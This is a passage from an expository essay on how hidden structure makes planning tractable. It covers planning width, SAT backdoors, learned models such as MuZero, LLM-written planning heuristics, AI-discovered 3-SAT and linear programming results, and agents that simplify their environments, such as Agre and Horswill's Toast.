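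They also gave an algorithm, iterated width (IW), that exploits low width. It is breadth-first search that discards any new state containing nothing novel. In the first round, IW(1), the search keeps a state only if it makes some fact true for the first time in the search. IW(2) also keeps a state if two facts are true together for the first time. Later rounds consider larger groups of facts until the algorithm finds a plan.

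A problem with 100 true-or-false facts can have up to 2^100 states, or about 10^30. IW(1) keeps only about 100 of them, and IW(2) keeps at most about 5,000. But the algorithm may throw away a state it needs to solve the problem.

The width of a problem determines which round is certain to succeed. Its definition uses a chain of small groups of facts, the first of which is true at the start. Adding one suitable action to any shortest plan for making one group true must produce a shortest plan for making the next group true, and any shortest plan for the last group must also be a shortest plan for the goal. The width, w, is the smallest number for which such a chain exists with no more than w facts in any group. Lipovetzky and Geffner proved that IW(w) finds a shortest plan in time that grows as n^w, where n is the number of facts.

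*Computing Planning Width* (Song, Umboh et al., 2026) gives an example from the blocks world. Block A sits on B, B sits on C, and the goal is to have C on A. The planner puts A and then B on the table, picks up C and places it on A. "Holding C" cannot serve as a stepping stone on its own, because the planner could get hold of C in equally few steps by putting B on A, which leaves A covered. Adding "nothing on A" rules that out, so the planner has to track two facts together, and the width is 2.

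To see how common low width is, Lipovetzky and Geffner took 37 kinds of test problem, mostly from planning competitions, and split each problem with several goals into single-goal problems, which gave them 37,921 problems in total. They recorded the first round in which IW solved each one. The number of that round can be lower than the problem's true width but never higher. Averaged over the 37 kinds, 37% of the problems needed only IW(1), another 51% needed IW(2), and fewer than 12% needed more.

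With limits of two hours and two gigabytes of memory per problem, IW solved 34,627 problems, compared with 8,762 for breadth-first search. IW did almost as well as a planner guided by a heuristic, which solved 34,849, even though IW doesn't use the goal to guide its search. These totals are a little inflated because more than half of the problems were of one very easy kind, VisitAll. IW solved about 79% of the remaining problems.

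However, splitting up the goals removed much of the difficulty. Real tasks usually have several goals, and Lipovetzky and Geffner acknowledge that the width of such problems is large. They therefore run IW repeatedly, each time stopping as soon as it has achieved one more goal without having to undo the earlier ones. This version solved 819 of 1,150 unsplit problems, against 789 for a simple heuristic planner. Its plans averaged 44 steps, compared with 137 for the heuristic planner, although VisitAll accounts for most of that gap.

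The repeated version did badly on some problems, such as Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, where it solved 3 of 30 problems and the heuristic planner solved 23. This is probably because a box pushed into a corner can never come out, so a planner that takes the goals one by one may reach a position from which it can't finish. The paper's best planner combined the novelty test with heuristics and other known techniques, and solved 1,070 of the 1,150 problems. Without the novelty test it solved 902, a bigger drop than from removing the heuristic.

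Song and colleagues recently showed that deciding whether a problem's width is at most a given number is PSPACE-complete, so in general it is as hard as solving the problem. There may therefore be no quick way to tell in advance whether a new problem has a shortcut of this kind. But IW doesn't need the width in advance, because it tries widths of 1, 2 and so on, and finishes early if the width is small.

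### Backdoors: how few choices settle the rest

A different measure applies to satisfiability (SAT) problems. Each consists of a long list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and the task is to determine whether some combination of values satisfies them all. Programmers often translate planning problems into this form, with one variable for each possible action at each step. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for every SAT problem, though AI systems found a faster worst-case method for 3-SAT, a standard version, in October 2026. But by 2003, programs could already handle SAT problems from planning and hardware checking with up to a million variables.

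Williams, Gomes and Selman (2003), in *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity*, explain this with the idea of a backdoor. A backdoor is a set of variables that, once given the right values, make the rest of the problem simple enough for a fast routine to solve. Solving a crossword can feel like this, when three or four long answers make all the short ones obvious. With a strong backdoor, whatever values the variables are given, the fast routine either finds a solution or shows that those values lead to none.

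In one example, a logistics planning problem with 6,783 variables has a backdoor of 12 variables, or 0.18% of the total. Twelve true-or-false variables have only 4,096 possible settings, while all 6,783 have more than 10^2,000. The other four problems tested had between 1,235 and 8,704 variables and backdoors of between 14 and 53. These backdoor sizes come from running a SAT program that was widely used at the time and recording the fewest variables it had to set before its fast routine could finish, so even smaller backdoors may exist.

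The figure of 4,096 is misleading, though, because it assumes that the right twelve variables are already known. There are about 2 × 10^37 ways to choose twelve variables from 6,783, and Williams and colleagues say that finding a small backdoor is also hard in general. They prove that even an exhaustive search for the backdoor is faster than trying every combination of values for all the variables if the backdoor contains less than about 23% of them, but the search time still grows exponentially, only at a slower rate.

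A good rule for guessing which variables matter helps far more. Williams and colleagues show that with such a rule, the solving time becomes polynomial if the backdoor is no larger than about the logarithm of the number of variables. How hard the logistics problem is in practice therefore depends on whether a program has a rule that leads it to the twelve variables.

However, this study's evidence for small backdoors is thin. It covers five problems, all of which have solutions. The best programs of 2003 could already solve all five, so a problem with no small backdoor would have been less likely to be included. Randomly generated SAT problems tend not to have small backdoors.

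### Are the test problems easy because people designed them?

Human design could explain much of this hidden structure. A researcher who writes a test problem decides which facts to include, and usually picks a task that people already know how to do. Bonet and Geffner (2024), in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*, note that there was no good explanation for why so many single-goal test problems have low width. They connect low width with the existence of general policies, which are rules that solve every problem of a given kind, however large. "Put everything on the table, then build" is one such rule, though it doesn't give the shortest plan. If people tend to invent problems for which they have such a rule in mind, those problems will tend to have low width.

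But that can't be the whole explanation, because Lipovetzky and Geffner proved that the width is at most 2 for any single goal in the blocks world, a standard logistics problem and sliding-tile puzzles, whatever the size or starting position. The result therefore doesn't depend on picking easy examples. Low width also turns up in puzzles designed to be difficult, such as Sokoban, where 73% of the single goals needed no more than IW(2). These puzzles are hard because all the goals have to be achieved together.

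The question matters because the argument depends on structure that people have overlooked. Offices, warehouses and roads are also designed by people, so they may well contain as much structure as the test problems do. But people usually know about the structure they put there. A warehouse manager, for example, already knows that the shelves are in numerical order. Cells, markets and weather systems had no designer who knew the rule in advance, and a large shortcut in one of these would be much more valuable, but the test problems include almost nothing like them.

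Still, people can miss structure even in things they made. Researchers had been testing planners on the blocks world since the early 1970s, but it took about forty years for anyone to prove that tracking two facts at a time is enough to reach any single goal in it. This is a reason to expect that more important problems also have unnoticed shortcuts. Human researchers found the blocks-world shortcut and published it, so any planner can now use it.

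## Can AI systems find such shortcuts for themselves?

People devised the planning methods described so far. AI systems have since found shortcuts of their own in games, planning tasks and mathematics. How strongly these examples support the argument depends on how much people helped, whether people already knew the shortcut, and whether it saves work on problems of a realistic size.

### Learning what to leave out

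MuZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, learned its own simplified model of each game it played. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, had the rules of chess and Go built in, so it could work out exactly which position would follow any move. MuZero had to learn from experience what its moves led to. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) describe the method in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*.

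MuZero turns its recent observations into a hidden state, an array of numbers with no fixed meaning. From a hidden state and an action, it predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. This avoids the more obvious approach of learning to predict a video game's next screen, which wastes effort if most of the screen is scenery. MuZero also estimates which actions are promising in each hidden state and how much reward is still to come (the state's value). To choose a move, it builds a tree of predicted hidden states and mostly explores the branches that look best.

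During training, the program revisits short stretches of games it has played and adjusts its predictions to match the rewards it received, how the game later turned out, and the moves its search favored. It isn't trained to redraw the screen, so it can drop any detail that doesn't help with those predictions.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median lead over random play was about twenty times a human tester's. But it needed the equivalent of more than ten years of continuous play on each Atari game to find its simplifications.

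Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) worked out what a model like this has to get right in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose that v assigns a value to every state, and that an agent follows a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions. The agent can estimate the value of its present state s by looking one step ahead:

T_π v(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)],

where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if this calculation gives the same answer in the model as in the environment for all of them.

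For example, suppose that the parcel robot needs one minute to reach the elevator and four more to finish the delivery. Somebody hangs either a red or a blue poster beside the elevator, at random. If each minute costs one point and γ is 1, the true value of heading for the elevator is

−1 + (½ × −4) + (½ × −4) = −5.

A model in which the poster is always red also gives −1 − 4 = −5, although it is wrong about the poster half the time, because this error never affects a delivery. But the model is useless if the owner then asks the robot to find the blue poster.

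Grimm and colleagues proved that as the set of policies and value functions grows, fewer models qualify, until only an exact copy of the environment's behavior is left. A planner's model can therefore leave out more when the planner has a narrower range of uses. Their follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), showed that a weaker requirement avoids this restriction. If a model only has to predict each policy's long-run value correctly for one fixed reward, many different models qualify even when the set includes every policy.

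*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's models did not evaluate policies well if these differed from the ones MuZero had used to gather its experience. This limited how much MuZero could improve its play by planning with the models. It is a serious weakness in an AI meant to plan better than people, because the AI would have no experience of carrying out a plan nobody has thought of.

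Leaving out as much as possible is not always best. DreamerV3, described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner et al., 2025), learns to reconstruct what it observes. It was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without learning from human examples. When the researchers switched off different parts of its training signal, its performance fell more without reconstruction than without reward and value prediction. Collecting a diamond takes a long series of steps, so a program that learned only from rewards would have little to learn from at first.

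### Writing a program instead of a plan

Language models can plan by writing out a plan for each task, or by writing a program that helps solve a whole family of tasks.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the direct approach on 360 newly generated tasks from eight families, including the blocks world and Sokoban. The models received one prompt per task and could not use tools, and a separate program checked every step of their plans. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205 tasks, while LAMA, a strong conventional planner, solved 204 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 500 steps.

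The researchers then replaced every name in the tasks with a random string, so that an action called "pick up" might become "xqv7". This makes no difference to LAMA, but GPT-5's total fell to 152, and another model, DeepSeek R1, fell from 157 to 93. The models had evidently relied partly on what the words mean.

One family, Spanner, suggests that they also found real structure. An agent walks down a one-way corridor, picks up spanners, and uses them to tighten nuts at the far end. Each spanner works only once, so an agent that walks past too many can never finish. The task is trivial for a planner that notices this. LAMA solved 15 of the 45 Spanner tasks, while GPT-5 solved all 45 with the normal names and 38 with the random ones. GPT-5 may have worked out the structure from the rules, or it may have recognized a familiar puzzle despite the random names.

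These models are now more than a year old, so the totals probably understate what current ones can do. But a model that matches LAMA may still need far more memory. LAMA ran on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory, while Corrêa and colleagues put the requirement for DeepSeek R1 at over 1,000 gigabytes.

Having a language model write a program can be far cheaper, because the same program can be reused for many tasks. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), the same three researchers asked language models to write heuristics, which estimate how far a state is from the goal, as short Python programs. Generating 25 candidate programs with DeepSeek R1 cost about 77 cents. That is less than a cent per task for 90 tasks, and would be less than a hundredth of a cent per task for 9,000. In the direct test, R1 cost a little over a cent per task, regardless of the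 number of tasks. The comparison leaves out the processor time needed to test the candidates and run the planner.

The program also has to capture something true of the whole family of tasks, whereas a plan only has to work once. The researchers tested all 25 candidates on 99 training tasks, kept the one that solved the most, and tried it on new tasks, most of them much larger. The largest blocks-world task had 29 blocks in training and 488 in testing. A bad heuristic could slow the planner but couldn't make it produce an invalid plan, because an ordinary search program still checked every action.

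A simple planner solved 373 of 720 test tasks with R1's heuristics, 243 with FF (a standard heuristic that works for any family), and 120 with blind search. Even a much faster planner solved only 324 with the best standard heuristic. A specialized learning method solved 371, about the same as R1's heuristics.

R1 did not always find the best shortcut. In Spanner, the agent only has to pick up the first n spanners it comes to, where n is the number of nuts. R1's program instead assigned the nearest available spanner to each nut and added up the distances. It still solved 70 of 90 tasks, compared with 30 for each standard heuristic.

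### Learning from a counterexample

Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) improved the method in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* by telling the model exactly where its program had failed. They wanted heuristics good enough for hill climbing, in which a planner keeps moving to a state with a lower estimate and never goes back. Hill climbing is very fast, but it fails if it reaches a state from which no move leads to a lower estimate. A heuristic is "direct" if this can't happen on any path the planner might take.

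A checking program followed the downhill paths in the training tasks until it reached a state where the heuristic got stuck. It sent that state to the language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with the estimates for the state and its neighbors, and the model wrote a new version of the heuristic. This continued until the heuristic passed every training task or the model ran out of attempts.

Gemini had to repair how its first heuristic handled the blocks-world deadlock, in which blocks A and D each sit where the other has to go. The heuristic counted two actions for each misplaced block, giving an initial estimate of 4. If the robot arm picked up D, the heuristic subtracted 1 for the block in the arm but added 2 because it only then counted A as being in the way, which raised the estimate to 5. Picking up either block therefore seemed to move the planner further from the goal, and it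 got stuck at the start. The final version detects the deadlock before the arm moves anything and starts with an estimate of 6, so a move to 5 counts as progress.

Pereira and colleagues tested the repaired heuristics on 900 tasks from ten families, with five minutes per task. They also tested FF and a new set of heuristics that Gemini wrote using the earlier method. They ran these with hill climbing and with best-first search, which can back up and try another route.

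| Heuristic | Solved with best-first search | Solved with hill climbing |
|---|---|---|
| FF | 298 | 30 |
| Best of 25 written by Gemini | 573 | 430 |
| Written and repaired by Gemini | not reported | 623 |

With the repaired heuristics, hill climbing reached a dead end once in 2,700 test runs, and every other failure was due to the time limit. The model needed an average of 3.4 attempts per family, compared with 25 before.

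The paper also reports that checking the candidates took about a thousandth of the processor time, 10.75 minutes per family instead of 206.25 hours. This probably overstates the saving, because the larger figure is exactly what 25 candidates would use on 99 tasks if every run lasted the full five minutes, and many runs would have finished sooner.

Some of the searching may also have moved into the heuristic. Gemini could write any Python code, including code that looks several moves ahead before returning an estimate. In Sokoban the heuristic never got stuck, yet the planner solved only 30 of 90 tasks before time ran out. Even so, a better description of the goal clearly helped. When the researchers kept the repair loop but told the model only which task its program had failed to solve, hill climbing solved 412 tasks instead of 623. People, rather than Gemini, came up with directness as the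 goal description and with the program that checks for it.

### Working out the rules of a new game

Planning researchers have written about the blocks world and Sokoban for decades, so a language model may be repeating text about them from its training data. ARC-AGI-3 avoids much of this problem by using unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of AI reasoning, introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game has several levels. A player sees a grid of colored cells and has a few controls but no instructions, so it has to find out what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win.

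The score depends on how many actions the AI takes compared with people who are new to the game. If people need h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, its score for the level is

(h/a)^2,

up to a maximum. Squaring makes wasted actions expensive. An AI that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A very low score can therefore come from solving levels clumsily as well as from failing to solve them.

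When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all its environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. If each model finished every level and took the same proportion of extra actions on each, Astra took about 19% more actions than people did on the standard setup, and Fable about 13% more.

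This is the best evidence here that AI systems can find structure in an unfamiliar world. It rules out the view that they only find shortcuts somebody has already written down. But the games are small, and people designed them for other people to solve, so each has simple rules that can be found. The score also counts only actions, so there is no limit on how long a model can think between them. If an AI reaches the human score by thinking much more than a person does, that doesn't show it can plan better with the same amount of thought.

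It is also unclear how much of the result in the adapted setup should be credited to the model. The adaptation, however it worked, raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 points, and human players don't need one.

### A faster method for 3-SAT

AI systems have also found previously unknown methods. One example involves 3-SAT, the version of the satisfiability problem in which each condition can be met in up to three ways, as in "x is true, or y is true, or z is false".

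With n true-or-false variables, there are 2^n combinations of values. Before October 2026, the fastest known methods took about 1.307^n steps, or 2^(0.386n). For 100 variables, that is about 4 × 10^11 steps instead of 10^30. Researchers had gradually lowered the base to 1.307, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, implied a limit to such improvements. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero.

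The hypothesis is false, because AI systems found methods that take 2^o(n) steps. The o(n) stands for an exponent that grows more slowly than n, so that as a fraction of n it shrinks toward zero. The square root of n is an example. Compare a method that takes 2^√n steps with one that takes 2^(0.01n):

| Variables | 2^√n | 2^(0.01n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2^10 | 2^1 |
| 10,000 | 2^100 | 2^100 |
| 1,000,000 | 2^1,000 | 2^10,000 |

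The square-root method is slower below 10,000 variables but faster above that. It would still eventually become faster if a smaller positive number replaced 0.01, however small that number was.

Models at two companies found such methods independently. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on October 16, after writing 14 million tokens (short pieces of text) with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is harder than finding out whether one exists. OpenAI announced its own result ten days later in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Both results have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

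The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the consequences in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. OpenAI's method takes

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, apart from a factor that grows only polynomially. The O hides a constant multiplier. Even if that constant were 1, the exponent would fall to half of n only when n reached about 10^77, which is not far short of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

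The actual algorithm starts to help only on even larger problems. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculated from OpenAI's own settings that it tries every combination unless a problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (conditions). No computer could store such a problem. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new approach will never beat CDCL, the method that practical SAT programs use. When a CDCL program reaches a contradiction, it works out which choices caused the contradiction and adds a condition that prevents it from repeating them.

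The result also leaves most hard problems as hard as before. A 2^o(n) method can still be much slower than a polynomial one, so the result does not show that P = NP, that is, that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Fortnow points out that it gives no faster way to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Programmers can translate that problem into 3-SAT, but the translation adds so many variables that the speedup disappears. If n cities became n^2 variables, for example, the exponent would still be bigger than n even after a large cut.

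The result also does not make planning easy in general. In the worst case, a plan can be exponentially long, so its translation into SAT would be exponentially large before any program began to solve it.

### Linear programming

A month later, OpenAI released a result on linear programming, a kind of problem that planners in industry solve all the time. It means choosing quantities to maximize or minimize a weighted sum of them, subject to limits on other weighted sums. A delivery company might use it to find the cheapest way to divide parcels among its routes, given how many each route can carry.

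Polynomial-time methods for linear programming have existed since 1979, but their bounds on the number of arithmetic steps depend on how many digits the data contain. Writing a cost as 3.14159265 instead of 3 can raise the bound. A strongly polynomial method has a bound that depends only on how many quantities and limits there are. Sophie Huiberts, who studies optimization, describes the discovery of such a method in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), and counts finding one among the field's two big open problems.

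The other was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which OpenAI's system disproved in the same release. The system had therefore found one shortcut and ruled out another that people had hoped for. The allowed solutions to a linear program form a many-sided solid, usually in far more than three dimensions. The popular simplex method walks along the solid's edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best corner. The conjecture was that a reasonably short walk exists between any two corners. Because this is false, no rule for choosing which edge to follow can make the simplex method fast on every problem.

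It is less clear how much time the new method will save. The simplex method usually runs quickly, although it can be very slow in the worst case, and companies already use it to solve very large linear programs, so a better guarantee helps most with rare, difficult inputs.

### What the designers lacked

The theorems are the only clear cases where nobody already knew the shortcut. Researchers had studied 3-SAT and linear programming for decades without finding these methods, and Claude found its algorithm without help. "No human input" presumably refers to the search for a proof, not the choice of problem, since people had named the Exponential Time Hypothesis 27 years earlier.

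These discoveries are also rarer than the headlines suggest. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a model that had worked on a large set of open problems, including one on a faster method for multiplying large tables of numbers. Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026) that the model solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. That rate is extraordinary for research mathematics, but a planner that depended on finding a new shortcut would usually have failed.

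The designers soon caught up, too. Anthropic published its algorithm eleven days after Claude found it, labeled as only partly understood by people. OpenAI described its manuscripts as raw research data and asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, two other researchers, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had posted simpler proofs, and Fortnow was recommending O'Donnell's to anyone who wanted to follow the argument. This is evidence that people can understand an AI's shortcuts, at least when the AI writes them down as proofs.

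People had less to learn from the planning programs. The deadlock that Gemini's heuristic detects is the one Gupta and Nau described in 1992, and an expert could have written a good heuristic for each of the ten families by hand. Using a model saves that labor, because it can write a heuristic for a new family in a few attempts. This could matter a great deal for planning problems that no expert has time to study. MuZero's designers, by contrast, could not have written down what its hidden states contain, but they could copy the program and use it whenever they liked.

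AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, found a shortcut that was new to its designers and useful in practice. It uses language models to write programs and keeps improving the ones that score best. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) reports that the system found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centers, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. At Google's scale that is worth a lot of money, but it is far less than the thousandfold savings that are possible in theory. Google also chose the problem, wrote the program that scored the candidates, and received the benefit.

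In each of these cases, the AI could find out easily and reliably whether its shortcut worked. MuZero had the game's score, Gemini had a program that looked for counterexamples, and Lean could check Claude's proof. An AI trying to simplify a company's supply chain would have no such check. It might have to wait months to learn whether its idea had helped, and by then prices, suppliers and customers would have changed as well.

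## How can an agent change its surroundings to make planning easier?

MuZero and the programs that wrote heuristics made planning easier without changing the world. An agent can also rearrange its surroundings until its existing planning method is good enough. Much of the theory behind this dates from the 1990s, when researchers in AI and cognitive science were trying to explain how people, animals and simple robots manage everyday tasks with so little planning.

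### Changing the graph

In *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself* (1996), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh, like the planning programs, describes a task as a graph of situations linked by actions. He calls this graph the task environment and gives each link a cost. Most actions move the agent along a link, but Kirsh is interested in actions outside the task, which can change the graph itself.

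Tools are the clearest example. A tray lets someone carry several objects at once, so reaching the goal takes fewer actions. A stone hammer lets a chimpanzee crack harder nuts, so it can reach situations that it could not reach before. But a tool that is seldom useful, like a stored macro that is seldom useful, only adds to the actions that the agent has to consider.

Maintenance makes awkward situations rarer. One of Kirsh's examples is a car, which is easier to service regularly than to repair after a breakdown. Squirrels store nuts in the fall so they don't have to find nuts under the snow.

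An agent can also refuse hard cases, which Kirsh calls the "Just Say No" strategy. A beaver that skips a difficult stream doesn't need the skill to dam it. This changes the beaver's task but not the stream. The beaver succeeds more often without getting better at building dams, so an agent that chooses its own tasks can look more capable than it is.

Kirsh also includes scouting ahead among these changes. In his example, a lion that attacks a herd of wildebeest at once can expect a payoff of 4.5. If it first climbs a hill to see where the large and small animals are, it can expect 5, so the climb is worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than 0.5. Kirsh argues that scouting changes the graph because it changes how far each situation is from the goal on average. It seems simpler to say that the lion has improved its model, since the wildebeest haven't moved.

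These strategies matter most to an animal that already divides its time among its tasks as well as possible. Unless its body or skills change, it can do better only by moving elsewhere or by getting more benefit from one of its tasks. Kirsh calls a change "super-optimal" if it increases the benefit from one task by more than it reduces the benefit from others. Some shortcuts don't qualify. For example, a chimpanzee that leaves its nutcracking stone in a convenient place won't have to search for it next time, but the stone may alert predators.

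### Making the same graph easier to think about

Other actions leave the graph intact but reduce the mental work. Kirsh illustrates this with the game of 15, in which two players take turns picking up cards numbered from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three cards that add up to 15 wins. Most people find it hard to keep track of the sums. If the players lay the cards out in a square with rows 8-1-6, 3-5-7 and 4-9-2, every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. No other three cards do, so the game is now tic-tac-toe. Each position in one game matches a position in the other, but players can now see a threat without adding up cards.

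Kirsh's experiments suggest that such changes help a great deal. When people counted 30 mixed nickels, dimes and quarters without touching or pointing at them, they were wrong more than half the time. Pointing reduced the error rate to about 35%, and moving the coins reduced it to about 20%. In a pilot study where people had to find the longest of twenty scattered sticks, those who could not point at or touch the sticks took over 55% longer and made more than three times as many errors.

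People also make these changes without being told to. Everyone who was free to move the sticks sorted them into piles. Kirsh describes an 18-month-old girl who had twice solved a wooden puzzle and seemed to have memorized where the pieces went. When he turned the board upside down, she tried the first piece in two wrong places before she found the right one. She then turned the board the right way up and quickly put in the rest. Turning the board let her use what she remembered, even though it brought no piece closer to its hole.

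This is some evidence that simplifying comes naturally to people, although it is limited to a small pilot study and one child. The same changes might not help a machine. A program that plays the game of 15 gains almost nothing from the square layout, because it can add three numbers instantly and it searches the same graph either way. It might instead have trouble recognizing the cards through a camera, in which case a barcode on each card would help it a lot, though it wouldn't help a person.

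### Keeping things in their places

Hammond (1990) argued in *Learning and Enforcement* that many regularities that look natural exist because somebody imposed them to make planning and learning easier, whereas people who study machine learning usually assume that the world has regularities for a machine to find. Hammond and Converse (1991) concluded from this, in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, that an agent that stays in one place for a long time can create and maintain regularities, which they called stabilization. Discussing a later paper on the subject, *The stabilization of environments* (1995) by Hammond, Converse and Grass, Kirsh gives the example of a cook who can count on finding clean glasses in the cupboard only because someone keeps putting them back.

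An agent can hold other things steady besides location. A family that shops every Saturday doesn't have to work out when to go, and if it never lets the milk run out, it doesn't have to plan a breakfast without milk. An automatic payment keeps a bill paid without anyone thinking about it. A commuter who always takes the same route has to learn only one. An agent can also leave itself cues. *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) gives the example of putting things by the door as soon as one realizes they need to be taken to work.

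A small calculation shows how much stability can save. Suppose that a kitchen robot uses six objects, and that each may be in any of four cupboards. The number of possible layouts is

4^6 = 4,096.

If each object has a fixed place, the kitchen has only one layout. A robot that had to write a complete plan before entering would need to allow for 4,096 layouts if the kitchen were untidy, but only one if it were tidy.

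But few robots would plan like that. Most would open cupboards until they found what they wanted, which takes an average of 2.5 cupboards per object. If the robot fetches the six objects one at a time and forgets what it has seen, it opens about 15 cupboards, compared with 6 in a tidy kitchen. A robot that remembers what it has seen opens at most four, because by then it has looked in every cupboard. If the six fixed places are spread over all four cupboards, it opens four in the tidy kitchen too, so tidiness saves this robot very little.

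A stable environment helps an agent most if the agent has a poor memory or slow perception. A more capable agent may have less reason to simplify its surroundings, which weakens the idea that any intelligent agent would want to. Such an agent still benefits if the environment is too big to search, as a warehouse is.

Stability also has to pay for its upkeep. If it takes C seconds to set up, saves s seconds per use and needs m seconds of upkeep per use, it pays off after n uses only if

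n(s − m) > C.

Suppose the forgetful robot takes ten seconds to open a cupboard, so that a tidy kitchen saves it 90 seconds per meal. Choosing a place for each object took half an hour, and returning the objects to their places adds 30 seconds per meal. The robot therefore saves a net 60 seconds per meal and recovers the half hour after 30 meals. But if people keep moving things and the upkeep rises to 100 seconds per meal, the robot loses time however long it stays.

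The formula treats every second as equally valuable, which Kirsh thinks is unrealistic. An agent may have nothing better to do now and be very busy later, so it makes sense to tidy up in spare moments, especially if it can't tell when the next one will come. Kirsh adds that maintenance prevents some mistakes by keeping situations familiar. An agent that has learned what to do in the usual cases may mistake a new case for one of them and do the wrong thing.

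Often the best policy is to keep up a routine without asking whether it is needed. In Agre and Horswill's example, hospital staff can't see germs, so they wash their hands, disinfect every surface on a schedule, and assume that a tongue depressor is clean if it is in its wrapper and dirty if it is in the trash. In principle, they could instead monitor every patient constantly and treat each infection as it became severe. They would follow the routine even on a day with no patients. Some of the work is unnecessary, but the staff don't have to figure out which part.

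### A cook with no memory

Agre and Horswill built a program called Toast to show how much work an orderly environment can save. Toast is a cook in a simulated kitchen. It takes orders for dishes and prepares several at once, although it has no plan and no memory of what it has done. At each tick of the clock, it follows a simple procedure:

1. Choose an ingredient that is already on its way to becoming a dish.
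2. Look up the action that takes this ingredient to its next stage.
3. If the action needs tools, choose some of the right kind.
4. If the tools are clean, perform the action. If not, clean one of them.

In one run, Toast had to make an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, and set the table. It put bread in the toaster while the butter melted for the omelette, and laid out the cutlery while the bread toasted. It was only looking for something it could do next, though a person watching might think it had planned this to save time.

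Looking up the next action is enough because of how the ingredients and tools change. An egg goes from fresh to broken to beaten to cooked, and then to burnt if the cook keeps heating it. At each stage only one action takes it further, so the branching factor is 1, and 1^d = 1 for a recipe of any length d. Tools get dirty, but the cook can always wash them without affecting anything else. The cook can therefore act as if tools were always clean, and wash any that turn out to be dirty.

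The objects are also nearly independent. Six eggs, each at one of five stages, have 5^6 = 15,625 possible combinations, but the lookup table needs only one line per stage, because work on one egg doesn't undo work on another. Sussman's anomaly, in which stacking one block correctly gets in the way of stacking the next, doesn't occur here. Agre and Horswill argue that everyday surroundings are mostly like the kitchen, because people have arranged them so that tasks don't interfere.

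The cook still has to know which egg it is working on. In the original version of Toast, any egg that was no longer whole was one the cook had started. A later version used location instead, with eggs in use on the counter or in the pan and the rest in the refrigerator. Either way, the cook can find its place by looking, and it can look again if something unexpected happens. In Agre and Horswill's even simpler version with two work areas, the cook works on whichever egg is in front of it and turns around from time to time.

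These conventions save work only if everyone follows them. If a guest leaves a spare egg on the counter, the cook will probably cook it. The cook must also be consistent about which egg it chooses. If it picks an uncooked egg at random each time, it may start on more and more eggs and never finish one. The kitchen also needs enough pans and burners, which are hard to share because they stay in use until the food is done. With too few, the cook has to schedule their use, which is the sort of planning Toast was designed to avoid.

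Agre and Horswill also assume in their proofs that the cook can always do nothing and leave things as they are, which they acknowledge is not a trivial assumption. A real egg in a hot pan, for example, keeps cooking while the cook makes toast.

Toast keeps its kitchen in order, but Agre and Horswill worked out how. They chose the conventions, wrote the table and designed a kitchen where both would work.

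### What each regularity is worth

Horswill's *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* gives a method for finding which facts about an environment let a machine do less. The method starts with a general machine that works in many environments. Each step uses one fact about the environment to replace part of the machine with something simpler that behaves the same way wherever that fact is true. The resulting specialized machine works at least wherever the general machine works and all the facts used are true.

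Horswill applied the method to Polly, a robot that gave tours of MIT's AI laboratory. A standard way for a robot to avoid obstacles is to compare the images from two cameras, calculate how far away everything is, and work out which parts of the floor are free. This takes a lot of computation and works poorly on plain carpet, which has no features to match between the two images.

The robot Polly used the plain carpet to find obstacles. It scanned each column of pixels in a single camera image from the bottom up until it reached texture, which it took to be an obstacle. The higher it got, the more free floor there was in that direction, so it turned toward the side with more carpet. A cheap personal computer could do this in real time.

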